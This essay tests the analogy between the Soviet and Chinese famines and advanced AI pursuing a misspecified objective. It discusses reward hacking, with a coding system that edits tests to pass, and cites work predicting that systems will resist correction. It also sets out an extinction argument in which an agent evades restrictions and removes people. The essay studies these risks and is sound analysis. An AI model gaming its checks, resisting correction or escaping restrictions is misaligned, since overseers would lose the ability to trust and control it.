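# Limits of Analogies Between State Famines and Advanced AI Optimisation

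## The famines and the argument drawn from them about AI

In the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, and in China between 1959 and 1961, millions of rural people starved while their governments drove them to produce more. Both governments had promised that higher output of grain and steel would make the country rich, and both kept taking grain from villages that had too little left to live on. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite these famines as precedents because in each, a powerful agent pursued a numerical target that left out something people needed. Others think the comparison is misleading because the two states were clumsy and badly informed and acted through vast numbers of officials, whereas the AI that worries researchers would be a single, very capable system.

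Neither famine was an anomaly. In *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that famine killed about seventy million people in the twentieth century, more than sixty per cent of them in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea.

### China and the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong, who had founded the People's Republic of China as a one-party state in 1949, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. *25. What was the Great Leap Forward?* calls it his most ambitious economic plan and dates it from 1958 to 1962; Meng and colleagues end it in 1961. Mao wanted a poor farming country to catch up with the industrial powers within a few years, and he used targets to pursue this. A target is a number or stated result that someone orders an agent to reach, such as tonnes of grain or steel. The most prominent target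 was for steel. The leadership resolved to double national output to 10.7 million tonnes within 1958, and villagers who had never worked metal melted down their cooking pots in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal they produced was useless. The leadership also set targets for grain, and local officials' careers depended on them.

The state had meanwhile taken away farming families' usual means of surviving a bad year. About 80 per cent of the population worked in agriculture. By the end of the 1950s collectivisation, the merging of private farms into collective ones, had left these people with no land of their own, no wages and no legal market in which to trade. New rural communes stored the grain and cooked it in communal kitchens. The government banned private grain stores, sometimes enforcing the ban with violent campaigns against hoarders, and kept peasants from moving away in search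 of food. Each year around November, farms had to deliver grain to the state under a system called procurement, and villagers lived on what remained. The state fed the cities with the procured grain, exported some of it in exchange for industrial equipment, and put some into reserve.

Grain production rose almost every year from 1949 to 1957, then fell in a few regions in 1958 and across much of the country in 1959 and 1960. The government blamed the weather. Meng and colleagues summarise later research that also attributes the fall to the Leap's transfer of resources from farming to industry, and to people working less hard because they earned nothing extra for their effort. The state still took a large share of the 1959 harvest because officials had set the quotas in advance, based on earlier years' production. The kitchens had served large meals, according to survivors, but they ran out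 of food early in 1960, and mortality peaked that spring. People scavenged and illegally ate unripe crops from the fields. They died of hunger itself, and disease, which causes most deaths in many famines, played a small part. The old and the very young died at the highest rates.

Nobody knows how many people died. Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million, based on estimates of 16.5 million by Ansley Coale in 1981, 30 million by Judith Banister in 1987, and 45 million by Frank Dikötter in 2010. The range is so wide because there was no reliable count at the time. Researchers have to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that normal mortality would have produced, and both the total and the normal number are uncertain. Local registers missed many deaths even in good years, so demographers scale the recorded figures up, but by different amounts. They also disagree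 about the normal death rate. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand a year lowers a three-year estimate of excess deaths by about two million. Dikötter worked from Communist Party archives, covered a longer period, and counted people who died of beatings and other violence as well as those who starved. Meng and colleagues are wary of the official figures, so they also look at the 1990 population. Where the famine was worst, fewer people born around those years had survived.

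### The Soviet Union

The Soviet case came a generation earlier. At the end of 1929 Joseph Stalin's government began to force peasants into collective farms on a mass scale, as part of a plan for rapid industrialisation. The plan depended heavily on grain, which fed the growing industrial cities and was exported to earn foreign currency for machinery. Officials assigned grain quotas to regions and farms, and they kept collecting after poor harvests in 1931 and 1932. Famine spread through Ukraine, Kazakhstan, the North Caucasus and the Volga region, and was worst in the winter and spring of 1932–33. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimated in 2004 that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union, a figure that Meng and colleagues cite. Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population, and the forced settlement of nomads and the loss of their herds did as much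 damage there as the grain quotas.

Historians disagree about the Soviet government's intentions in Ukraine. Some argue that Stalin's government meant Ukrainians to die, or at least used hunger as a weapon against them as a nation. They cite measures such as the January 1933 order that stopped starving peasants from leaving the republic. Others argue that the leadership seized grain with great brutality but had no plan to kill, and that the same policy also starved Russians and Kazakhs.

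The dispute matters for the comparison with AI because, if the government intended the deaths in Ukraine, they are no precedent for an agent that does harm through an oversight in its goal. This is less of a problem for the Chinese famine, since few historians believe that Mao's government set out to starve its peasants.

### The argument about AI

People use the famines to illustrate an argument about AI, but the argument does not depend on them. It uses three terms. An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best on some objective. Because a machine must be able to compute the objective, designers usually use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, a company that wants to be useful to its readers may count their clicks. A misspecified objective leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want.

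1. Designers can write down only part of what they want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, traces this to the difficulty of putting high-level human goals into formal mathematics, and treats the written objective in most real applications as a mere proxy for the developer's intent.
2. A capable system pursues what they wrote. The search ranks actions by score, and an action that would horrify the designers ranks high if its score is high.
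3. The things that the objective counts compete for resources with the things it omits. Labour or land that goes to something outside the objective adds nothing to the score, so a thorough search moves it elsewhere.
4. The system therefore sacrifices what the designers left out, and it sacrifices more of it as the search gets better.

Suppose a village has a hundred workers, each of whom can either smelt one tonne of steel or help bring in the harvest, and the objective counts only tonnes of steel. An even split scores 50, and putting everyone at the furnaces scores 100. A weak optimiser that tries only small changes to the existing arrangement might stop at sixty smelters, and the village would eat. A thorough one would put all hundred at the furnaces, and the crop would rot. This requires no malice. If asked, the designers would have said they wanted food too. They can add a rule that keeps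 forty workers in the fields, but that won't fix omissions they haven't noticed.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can fail. Hungry smelter workers make less steel, so an optimiser with an accurate picture of the village would keep enough people farming to feed them, because their food now raises its score. But the same reasoning gives it no grounds to feed anyone who cannot work. Something like this partial protection existed in China. According to Meng and colleagues, the central government took as much grain as it could while intending to leave rural workers enough to be productive. Adults in their prime did survive at higher rates than the old and the very young. That pattern is not evidence of a plan, since the old and the very young are the frailest in most famines, but it does show why the claim that "the system will need people alive" is less reassuring than it sounds.

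A related failure is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective as written while failing its purpose. A coding system told to make a set of tests pass can edit the tests, which earns a perfect score but leaves the program broken. In the village, the steel was real and only the harvest suffered, whereas in reward hacking even the thing that the objective was meant to count may not exist. The famines contain both patterns. The state collected real grain at the expense of people whose survival counted for too little in its plans, and local cadres (the party or state officials who carried out policy) also reported grain that nobody had grown. Anyone who cites the famines as a warning about "optimisation" ought to say which pattern they mean, because a remedy for false reports would not stop a state from taking real grain from hungry people.

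Step 2 assumes that the trained system pursues the written objective, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training cannot guarantee this, however good the specification. This leaves two gaps, one between the intent and the written objective and another between the written objective and what the system does. The paper cites recent mathematical results according to which strong optimisation can turn the combined gap into serious failure. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once it becomes a target. The closest parallel to the second gap in the famines is the cadre who was ordered to raise output and learned instead to please his superiors.

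### How writers use the comparison

Writers on AI cite the story of the Soviet nail factory more readily than the famines. Planners set the factory's target in tonnes, and it makes a few enormous nails that nobody can use. When they count nails instead, it makes a great many tiny ones. The story suits the argument well because the factory does exactly what the plan rewards. It is weaker as evidence, since the giant nail is best known from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* and is more safely treated as a joke about the system than as a record of a particular factory. The joke had a basis, because Soviet leaders and economists did complain seriously about goods that factories made needlessly heavy when the plan counted weight. But the story involves only wasted nails. Writers who want to argue that a misspecified objective can kill people need a case in which people died,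 so they turn to the famines.

Oddly, people who warn of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) seldom use the famines to illustrate misspecified objectives. They tend to use the story of Soviet nail factories for that, and to treat the Great Leap Forward, like the Vietnam War, as a case of collective folly in which insiders had warnings but carried on because nobody dared to report bad news. They then compare Mao's officials to the people who build AI, who might likewise chase benchmark scores and ignore signs of danger. That worry may be sound, but it concerns human institutions and would stand even if every AI system did precisely what its designers wanted.

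The argument also uses the Soviet famine, through the story of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of plant breeding the Soviet state imposed on its scientists. The story serves as a warning about a system that holds to a pleasing falsehood and explains away the failing crops. It fits the dates poorly, because Lysenko's dominance came mostly after the famine of 1932–33. His ideas are easier to connect with the famine in China, where enthusiasts of the Great Leap Forward followed them and planted seed far too densely.

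Another argument, common in online debate, treats Stalin's collectivisation as a well-meant policy that did immense harm because he had the power to carry it through. The argument is that ordinary people bungle their plans and get in one another's way, while an agent that reliably gets its way turns every error in its goals into a large one. Sceptics reply that Stalin may not have meant well, and that a dictator who spends much of his effort on staying in power does not reliably get his way in anything else.

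Some of those who compare the cases call the Great Leap Forward an instance of "goal misgeneralisation". Strictly, the term describes a system that receives correct feedback in training but learns a goal that merely happens to fit the training situations. The system then competently pursues that goal in new situations where it no longer matches what the designers wanted. In the standard demonstration, researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

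"Misspecified objective" describes Mao's steel and grain targets better than "goal misgeneralisation" does, and "reward hacking" better describes the false harvest reports. Officials did not infer a goal from well-chosen feedback, because their superiors gave them explicit but bad targets. If anything failed to generalise in 1959, it was the planners' forecast, since they based that year's grain quotas on the growth of earlier years and the growth had stopped. That was a failure of competence, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

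Other writers apply the Great Leap Forward to the AI industry, and their claim is easy to confuse with the one about AI systems. In *The AI Great Leap Forward*, an essay of 5 April 2026 that Fred Talks (2026) reprinted two days later, Hanchung Lee compares Mao's campaign with companies that order every employee to build something with AI. Lee likens the backyard furnaces to tools that look finished but give wrong answers, built by teams that have never trained or evaluated a model. The counterpart of the grain reports is one team's claim that AI cut its development time by 40 per cent, followed by another's claim of 60, when nobody asks how they measured it. Some companies rank employees by how many prompts they write. Mao's campaign against sparrows removed a predator of locusts and so lost the country more grain than the birds had eaten. Lee compares the sparrows to middle managers and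 software testers, whose value shows only after they have gone.

Lee's essay is a polemic that rests on anecdote and press reports, such as those about Klarna, a payments company that announced it would replace its sales software with AI-built tools and then bought another vendor's product. In the essay's comparison, AI corresponds to the steel, and the optimisers are the employees and their managers. An AI that sat unused on a server could still cause the trouble Lee describes if someone had set a target for using it. The same holds for The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era*, which likens current excitement about AI in China to the Leap's invented harvests. In the late 1950s idiom that the title refers to, "launching a satellite" meant announcing a fantastic production figure. Both pieces may be right about how people behave under a fashionable target, but neither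 is evidence about what a capable AI would do with a flawed target.

### The main objection

The Great Leap Forward missed its targets. Its steel was largely worthless, and grain production fell when it was meant to rise sharply. The AI argument concerns an agent that does harm in the course of hitting its target. The famines therefore seem to illustrate the opposite problem, and a critic can go through their causes and find a weakness at each point where the AI argument relies on a strength.

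Villagers ruined good iron because they did not know how to smelt. The central government misjudged the harvest, in part because local officials had lied to it. Even an honest report might have come too late, since, as Meng and colleagues argue, weak state capacity and political tension made communication hard and left the government unable to adjust quotas after setting them. The state was made up of a very large number of people with their own purposes, many of whom cared less about steel or grain than about surviving the next purge.

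Suppose that a single planner had run China in 1959 with accurate figures and the ability to act on them. It would have seen the harvest fail and cut procurement in the stricken districts, because the countryside as a whole still held enough food to prevent mass starvation. Even a planner that cared only about output would have done this, since it would have wanted the workforce alive for the next sowing. It also would not have melted down good pots to make unusable steel. On this view, the deaths came from ignorance, fear and bad organisation, and a more capable planner with the same targets would have avoided most of them. An advanced AI is, by assumption, that more capable planner, and a single machine has no obvious counterpart to the cadre who lied about his harvest to save his position.

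## When a past disaster is evidence about a new kind of agent

The objection that a capable planner would have avoided most of the deaths points to a large difference between Mao's government and an advanced AI. A difference does not by itself defeat a comparison, since any two cases differ in many ways. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. A ministry and a computer program can be analogous by that definition, even though one consists of people and the other of code. For the analogy to hold, the target, the pursuit of it and the deaths must be related in the same way in both cases.

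People who argue about AI often skip this check. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of AI metaphors, says that people draw comparisons, or attack other people's, so quickly that they often get confused about how to evaluate them.

### How philosophers assess an analogy

An argument from analogy infers that a new case shares some feature of a familiar source case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures on them because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with a column for each case. The rows show likenesses and differences between the two cases, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on each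 other, for instance whether the Earth's moon helps to support life.

Hesse sorted the features being compared using terms that John Maynard Keynes had used in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of features we know both cases share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. The argument's conclusion always comes from this last group.

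For the famines and AI, the positive analogy includes the use of a measurable target that omits much of what the people who set it want. The negative analogy includes the planners' poor information, if we assume the AI has good information. The neutral analogy includes many features. Mao's government controlled the food supply, but nobody knows whether an AI will ever control anything that people need to survive. The government also resisted correction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* predicts that training for performance and autonomy will favour systems that do the same, because restricting a system rules out some of its high-scoring courses of action. This is a theoretical forecast about very capable systems, so resistance to correction also belongs in the neutral analogy for now.

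Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agreed in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they agreed in a further one was nine in ten, but nobody knows how to count properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the people who present an analogy also choose which properties to list. An advocate will list similarities where a critic would list differences. Some similarities also give no support to the conclusion. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect line segments of one length to do so.

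Hesse therefore required a causal connection within the source case, and she rejected an analogy if the new case lacked something essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat flow on fluid flow. The total amount of a fluid stays constant as it flows, and Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once physicists found that this was untrue of heat.

Paul Bartha's account, from 2010, ties the test more closely to the conclusion that someone wants to draw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Bartha makes two demands:

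1. *Prior association.* The source case must contain a clear connection between the features that the two cases share and the feature that the argument carries over.
2. *Potential for generalisation.* There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A known difference in something that the connection depends on is a critical disanalogy, and it sinks the argument.

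Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, concedes that the test may be too vague or too permissive, but it is strict enough to expose weaknesses in most uses of the famines. "Mao's state had production targets, and millions starved" does not meet the first requirement because it states no connection between the two facts. A better argument would be that officials took grain that villagers needed because their superiors judged them on grain and hardly at all on whether villagers lived. A critic can then check whether each part of that explanation has a counterpart in AI. The critic can also propose a rival explanation, that the planners took the grain because they did not know how little there was. The rival explanation would not apply to an AI with good information, but the first one still could. Whether competence is a critical disanalogy therefore depends partly on what killed people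 in 1960, which is a question for historians.

Differences can strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to argue that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so its climate was less like Antarctica's than it is today. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold hinders life. People who fear AI similarly think that incompetence limited the damage Mao's state did, so a more competent agent would do more, while their critics think the incompetence caused the damage.

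### Two versions of the comparison

Comparisons between the famines and AI differ in which actor represents the AI. In what may be called the state-as-AI version, the government represents the AI and the peasants represent humanity. In the cadre-as-AI version, the local officials who met their quotas on paper represent the AI, and the central planners represent its developers.

| In the famine | State-as-AI version | Cadre-as-AI version |
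|---|---|---|
| Central planners | The AI | The developers |
| Local cadres | Parts of the AI | The AI |
| Peasants | Humanity | People whom the developers' decisions affect |
| Flawed objective | The national output target | The figures by which superiors judged a cadre |
| Feared result | The AI takes what people need to live | Developers act on results that are false |

The state-as-AI version has to get a good deal right:

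1. The state acted enough like a single agent for us to speak of its objective.
2. The deaths resulted from the pursuit of that objective, and not from an intention to kill or from mere bungling.
3. The AI would control something as necessary to life as grain.
4. People would be unable to stop it in time.
5. Greater capability would not remove the harm.

The analogy also lacks a counterpart to an AI's designers. Mao's government chose its own targets, whereas the argument about AI concerns designers who fail to convey what they want to something they have built. The famine may show what a powerful agent with a bad goal does to the people under it, but not how a machine would come to have such a goal.

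For the analogy between cadres and AI to hold, an AI system must learn reward hacking from training, without the fear and ambition that led cadres to falsify their figures. Its developers must also be unable to check its work easily, and someone must act on the false results in a way that hurts people who had no part in producing them, as the state did when it collected grain based on invented harvest figures. The system doesn't have to surpass its developers in general, but it must have more information than they do about the work in question, just as a cadre knew more about his own fields than officials in Beijing did.

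The false harvest reports weaken the analogy between the state and an AI, because they show that the state lacked accurate information about the effects of its own policies. The same reports are the main evidence for the analogy between the cadres and an AI. Someone who cites them to show that AI systems will cheat on their tests, and then concludes that a superintelligence would starve humanity, has switched from the second analogy to the first. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a system that cheats on tests would not necessarily seize the food supply.

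### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

People also use precedents to support different kinds of claims. A precedent can show that an outcome is possible or how it comes about and, with enough other cases, how often it happens.

The Great Leap Forward is enough to show that a government that has promised its people plenty can keep pursuing output while millions of them starve. Moving from governments to machines weakens the conclusion, though a modest form of it may survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a claim plausible: the claim may deserve investigation, or it may have some degree of probability. Philosophers divided roughly along these lines over Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might be inhabited. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little, while Mill dismissed it because we knew too little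 about the planets. The conclusion that we should check whether an AI could do something like this is as modest as Reid's. It can survive many disanalogies, far more than the conclusion that an AI probably will do something like this.

Estimating how often an outcome happens would require a list of campaigns that includes those in which nothing went wrong. We can learn how it comes about by studying a few cases closely, and the famines are most useful for this because historians and economists know a lot about them.

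One or two famines cannot establish a general law that any powerful agent with a flawed target does great harm. Scientists do sometimes generalise from a single careful experiment, but only when they control the conditions, and nobody controlled the conditions in China in 1959. If we already had such a law, we could apply it to AI directly and would not need the famines at all. A famine can still suggest a mechanism, which researchers can then look for in AI systems.

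### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Let T be the thesis that a highly capable AI with a misspecified objective would by default cause a catastrophe, and let F be the fact that states pursuing production targets starved their own people. Then:

P(T given F) = P(F given T) × P(T) / (P(F given T) × P(T) + P(F given not-T) × P(not-T))

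To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone gives T a 20 per cent chance of being true before considering the famines. If T is true, they think famines of this kind were 90 per cent likely, because flawed targets would then be dangerous whenever a powerful agent pursued them. If T is false, they think the famines were still 80 per cent likely, because incompetence is enough to cause them. Out of a thousand possible worlds, T is true in 200, and 180 of those have the famines. T is false in the other 800, and 640 of those have the famines. T is therefore true in 180 of the 820 worlds with famines, or about 22 per cent, so the famines raise this person's probability for T by only about two percentage points, even though they killed tens of millions of people.

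That is because of the 80 per cent figure. Someone who doubts that incompetence alone could cause such a famine might use 50 per cent instead, and would get about 31 per cent. Much of the disagreement over whether the precedent is strong is about this number.

The famines give more support to a narrower claim, that organisations which chase a target, AI companies included, tend to notice the harm late. Suppose this claim again starts at a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose also that the famines were 90 per cent likely if it is true and only 30 per cent likely if it is false, since organisations that usually noticed harm in time would seldom let people starve for so long. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the famines would then happen in 420, and the claim would be true in 180 of those, or about 43 per cent. The same evidence now supports a conclusion about the people who run the machines rather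 than about the machines themselves.

The two famines are not independent cases, because China's leaders had taken much of their system from the Soviet Union. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 90 and 30 per cent twice, once for each famine, which would raise the probability of the narrower claim to 69 per cent.

The calculation also treats the famines as new evidence, although everyone who debates this already knows about them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability because of something a person has already taken into account. The 20 per cent must therefore be what this person would have believed had they never heard of the famines, and few of us could say what that is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested a more modest use for analogies, to show that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a starting probability that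 later observations could raise. On that view, the famines might help to explain why someone starts at 20 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, and any change from there would have to come from evidence about AI.

### The cases that people leave out

Writers chose the famines because they were disasters, so they are not a random sample of history. Critics of AI analogies make a similar complaint about comparing AI training to raising a chimpanzee, which may maul its owner once it has grown. They argue that the comparison could equally have been to raising a golden retriever.

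In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander raises the same problem about planning in general. He worries that everyone who writes about the failures of top-down planning discusses the same three examples: Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília, and New York under the road-builder Robert Moses. He offers mandatory vaccination as a counter-example, and wonders whether the famous failures attract attention because they are rare.

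The eradication of smallpox fits his point well. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign with a ten-year deadline, and an early aim was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in affected countries. Coverage was a poor proxy for eradication. Vaccinators could raise it by revaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to find, and the disease persisted in places that reported high coverage. The campaign's leaders then put more effort into finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each one. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A large organisation with a numerical target and a measure that its staff could game had noticed the problem and changed course. People who cite the Great Leap Forward also do not mention the American aircraft programme of the Second World War. In 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000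 aircraft a year, and in 1944 industry built more than 90,000 without causing a famine.

Other omitted cases point the opposite way. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed the crop on which much of the population lived. About a million people died while merchants kept exporting food, and no government had set a production target. A production target did not cause the Bengal famine of 1943 either. These cases support the 80 per cent in the first calculation because they show that other factors can be enough to cause mass starvation. Meng and colleagues found that most twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, but lacking markets is not the same as having production targets.

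A disaster chosen because it was terrible is weak evidence of how often such disasters happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that history contains a hundred large campaigns driven by targets, and that each had a 3 per cent chance of ending in mass death. The chance that at least one did so is about 95 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it is almost 100 per cent. A writer who looks for a terrible example will very probably find one in either case, so finding one is almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

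Selection also weakens the narrower claim about noticing harm late, which had looked much stronger. When an organisation notices the harm early, there is usually no disaster to remember, so any list of famous disasters will consist largely of cases in which people noticed late, whatever organisations are normally like. Someone who takes this seriously might raise the 30 per cent to 70, and would then end up at about 24 per cent instead of 43. To improve on that estimate, we would need to compare the famines with campaigns like the one against smallpox and ask what allowed some organisations to see the harm in time.

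Despite these problems, a past disaster can still show that something is possible, because that takes only one genuine case. Most of what we can learn about mechanisms also still holds, although a mechanism that operates only in rare conditions may look more general than it is.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity he made in his laboratory. He inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. No safe experiment could test a comparison between famines and a catastrophic AI. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what kind of evidence could replace such an experiment. They formulate a hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position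 on whether it is true. In the weak version they study, extinction follows only in the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be unattainable in practice.

Their argument for the law starts from the familiar premises that people specify their goals imperfectly and that an agent with a misspecified goal will treat almost anything as a resource. It then adds that extreme disruption kills people, because they depend on their bodies and environment, and that the agent has a reason to remove people first, because they may object to the disruption. It also adds that restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent.

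Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

They then list what a model needs before it can test this argument. Things that matter to people must be more than simple labels in the model, which rules out a toy world with two actions called "help" and "harm". The agent must be able to take apart nearly anything, some outcome must represent extinction, and there must be at least one way around restrictions. The model's builder must also have chosen it because it is a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study. Chess meets this last condition for someone studying chess, but not for someone using it as a metaphor for war between medieval kingdoms.

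A rigorous proof also requires that experts be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets all the conditions except this one. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complex, so a model that met them all might be far too complex for proof. Experiments help little, because nobody should test a hypothesis about extinction by trying it out, and even indirect tests typically require someone to build powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger is real.

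If they are right, historical evidence is also nearly worthless for testing the law itself. The famines happened in the real world, so they meet the law's conditions about the environment. But the law is about optimisation without limit, and Mao's planners were nowhere near that. Whether a state starves thirty million people or stops in time, the law could still be true or false. The famines would not help much with a quantitative version of the law, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster. Every government in history sits near the weak end of that scale, so the cases are too close together to show how the risk changes as optimisation increases.

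Many uses of the famines also fail the condition about chess. A writer who picks the Great Leap Forward because it is horrifying is doing what the chess player does with medieval war. A researcher could meet the condition by choosing a case because its incentives and information resemble those of an AI project, though that case would probably be less dramatic than a famine.

But Kovarik and colleagues leave room for dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models could answer, and history can help with some of those. The famines are direct evidence that people leave vital things out of the goals they set, even when their own country's future is at stake, and we can study this evidence without building a dangerous machine. The famines also show that agents whose fate depends on approval can learn to produce the appearance of success, as the cadres did. There is a parallel in how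 developers train AI on human ratings. Kovarik and colleagues note that a system trained this way continuously can be understood as maximising human approval over the long term. The famines offer almost no evidence about whether a powerful agent could escape every restriction, because the peasants had no restriction on the state that would have taken cleverness to escape.

Their analysis covers only accidents with a misaligned AI agent, not deliberate misuse or the systemic risks that arise from how a whole society uses the technology. They expect systemic risks to be just as hard to demonstrate formally. Historical evidence is stronger for systemic risks, however. A claim that AI companies will ignore warnings while they chase a target compares one human organisation with another, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how a machine would behave.

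## How fixed grain quotas turned a poor harvest into mass death

Economists have tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the Chinese famine, which helps show how many people died because the state pursued its targets. The estimates overlap because some causes worked through others, but they rule out the simplest explanation, that the harvest failed and China ran out of food.

Officials fixed grain procurement quotas before the harvest, aiming to take everything beyond what a region needed to feed itself and sow its next crop.

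### A worked example

Suppose two farming regions each need 100 units of grain a year. The state expects the richer one to grow 200 and the poorer one 150, so it sets quotas of 100 and 50. Then the harvest falls by a fifth in both, to 160 and 120, but the quotas stay the same. After meeting them, the richer region has 60 units left and the poorer one has 70. Both regions starve, the richer one more severely, although together they grew 280 units and need only 200.

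Each quota equals the expected harvest minus the region's need, and the region eats what remains after delivery. So:

grain kept = need − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

The whole gap between the forecast and the harvest therefore comes out of the villagers' food, while the state gets all the grain it planned for. The richer region loses more because a fifth of 200 is 40 and a fifth of 150 is 30.

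Economists call a rule like this inflexible, because the quota does not change with the harvest, and progressive, because it takes a larger share from more productive regions (here, half rather than a third). The richer region ends up worse off only when the rule is both. If the state had demanded 75 units from each region, the richer would have kept 85 and the poorer 45.

A state that set its quotas after the harvest could leave 100 units in each region and take the remaining 60 and 20. Nobody in the countryside would starve. The state would receive 80 units instead of 150, so it would have to feed the cities first and give up exports or reserves. If the cities needed more than 80, some people would not have enough food under any rule.

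A rule that adjusts to the harvest can still take too much grain. If the state takes the same shares as it had planned, half of the richer harvest and a third of the poorer, each region keeps 80, which is still too little. The rule has to leave villagers the grain they need before the state takes any.

| Rule, after the harvest falls by a fifth | Richer region keeps | Poorer region keeps | State receives |
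|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas of 100 and 50 | 60 | 70 | 150 |
| A half and a third of the actual harvest | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Whatever exceeds 100 in each region | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Fixed quotas of 60 and 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The quotas in the last row are as rigid as those in the first, but nobody starves because they are small enough to leave people enough food in a bad year. In exchange, the state gives up 70 units of grain in every normal year. China did something similar after the famine. Meng and colleagues describe how the government left the procurement system largely unchanged but lowered its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965.

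### The evidence from China's provinces

The example simplifies an explanation that Meng and colleagues proposed after estimating how much food the countryside had. They used data from 19 of China's 24 provinces, where 77 per cent of the population lived and about 87 per cent of the famine deaths occurred. From the ages recorded in the 1953 census, they calculated that the average person needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, and 1,871 to support heavy labour and healthy growth in children. Most people who died in 1960 had depended on the 1959 harvest. After procurement, that harvest left the countryside with about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the survival level.

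The state would have had to take 73 per cent of the 1959 harvest for procurement alone to push average rural food supplies below survival level. The recorded share was 24 per cent.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how little food a rural population can live on, though the average was above even the higher threshold. Officials had inflated production figures during the Leap, and Meng and colleagues had to rely on figures that statisticians corrected after Mao's death. County records later assembled in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019) give a lower average for the Leap years, about 1,770 calories, which is too little for heavy labour but more than twice the survival level.

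If the average food supply was adequate, many people must have had far less. Death rates varied widely between places. In 1960, according to Kasahara and Li, 68.6 of every thousand people died in Anhui province, compared with 18.4 in neighbouring Jiangsu. A tenth of the counties in their data had 52 per cent of the excess deaths.

Meng and colleagues found that in the famine years, a province that grew 10 per cent more grain per person had about 1.4 per cent more deaths, where one would expect fewer. In ordinary years, a province's grain production per person had no clear relation to its death rate.

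False reports could have produced this pattern. If officials exaggerated most in the provinces where people were starving, the records would show high production alongside high mortality. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated what each province should have grown from its temperature, rainfall, soil, rural population and land area, using the relationship between these and the harvest in years outside the Leap. Higher estimated production still correlated with higher mortality. They also looked at 511 counties, again gauging the famine's severity from the 1990 population. Counties with natural conditions better suited to grain had fewer people of the ages born around the famine years, because fewer had been born or had survived.

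Meng and colleagues checked whether the productive provinces had more fanatical leaders, using several measures of political zeal, including the size of the 1957 purges and the share of people who ate in communal dining halls. They found that these provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

The quota rule explains the pattern better. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier. In 1959 production fell furthest in the provinces that usually grew most, though these remained the most productive. Their quotas were set for a larger harvest than they had, and the error was greatest where the harvest had fallen furthest. The quotas were rigid by design, because officials had less reason to falsify local reports that did not affect the quota.

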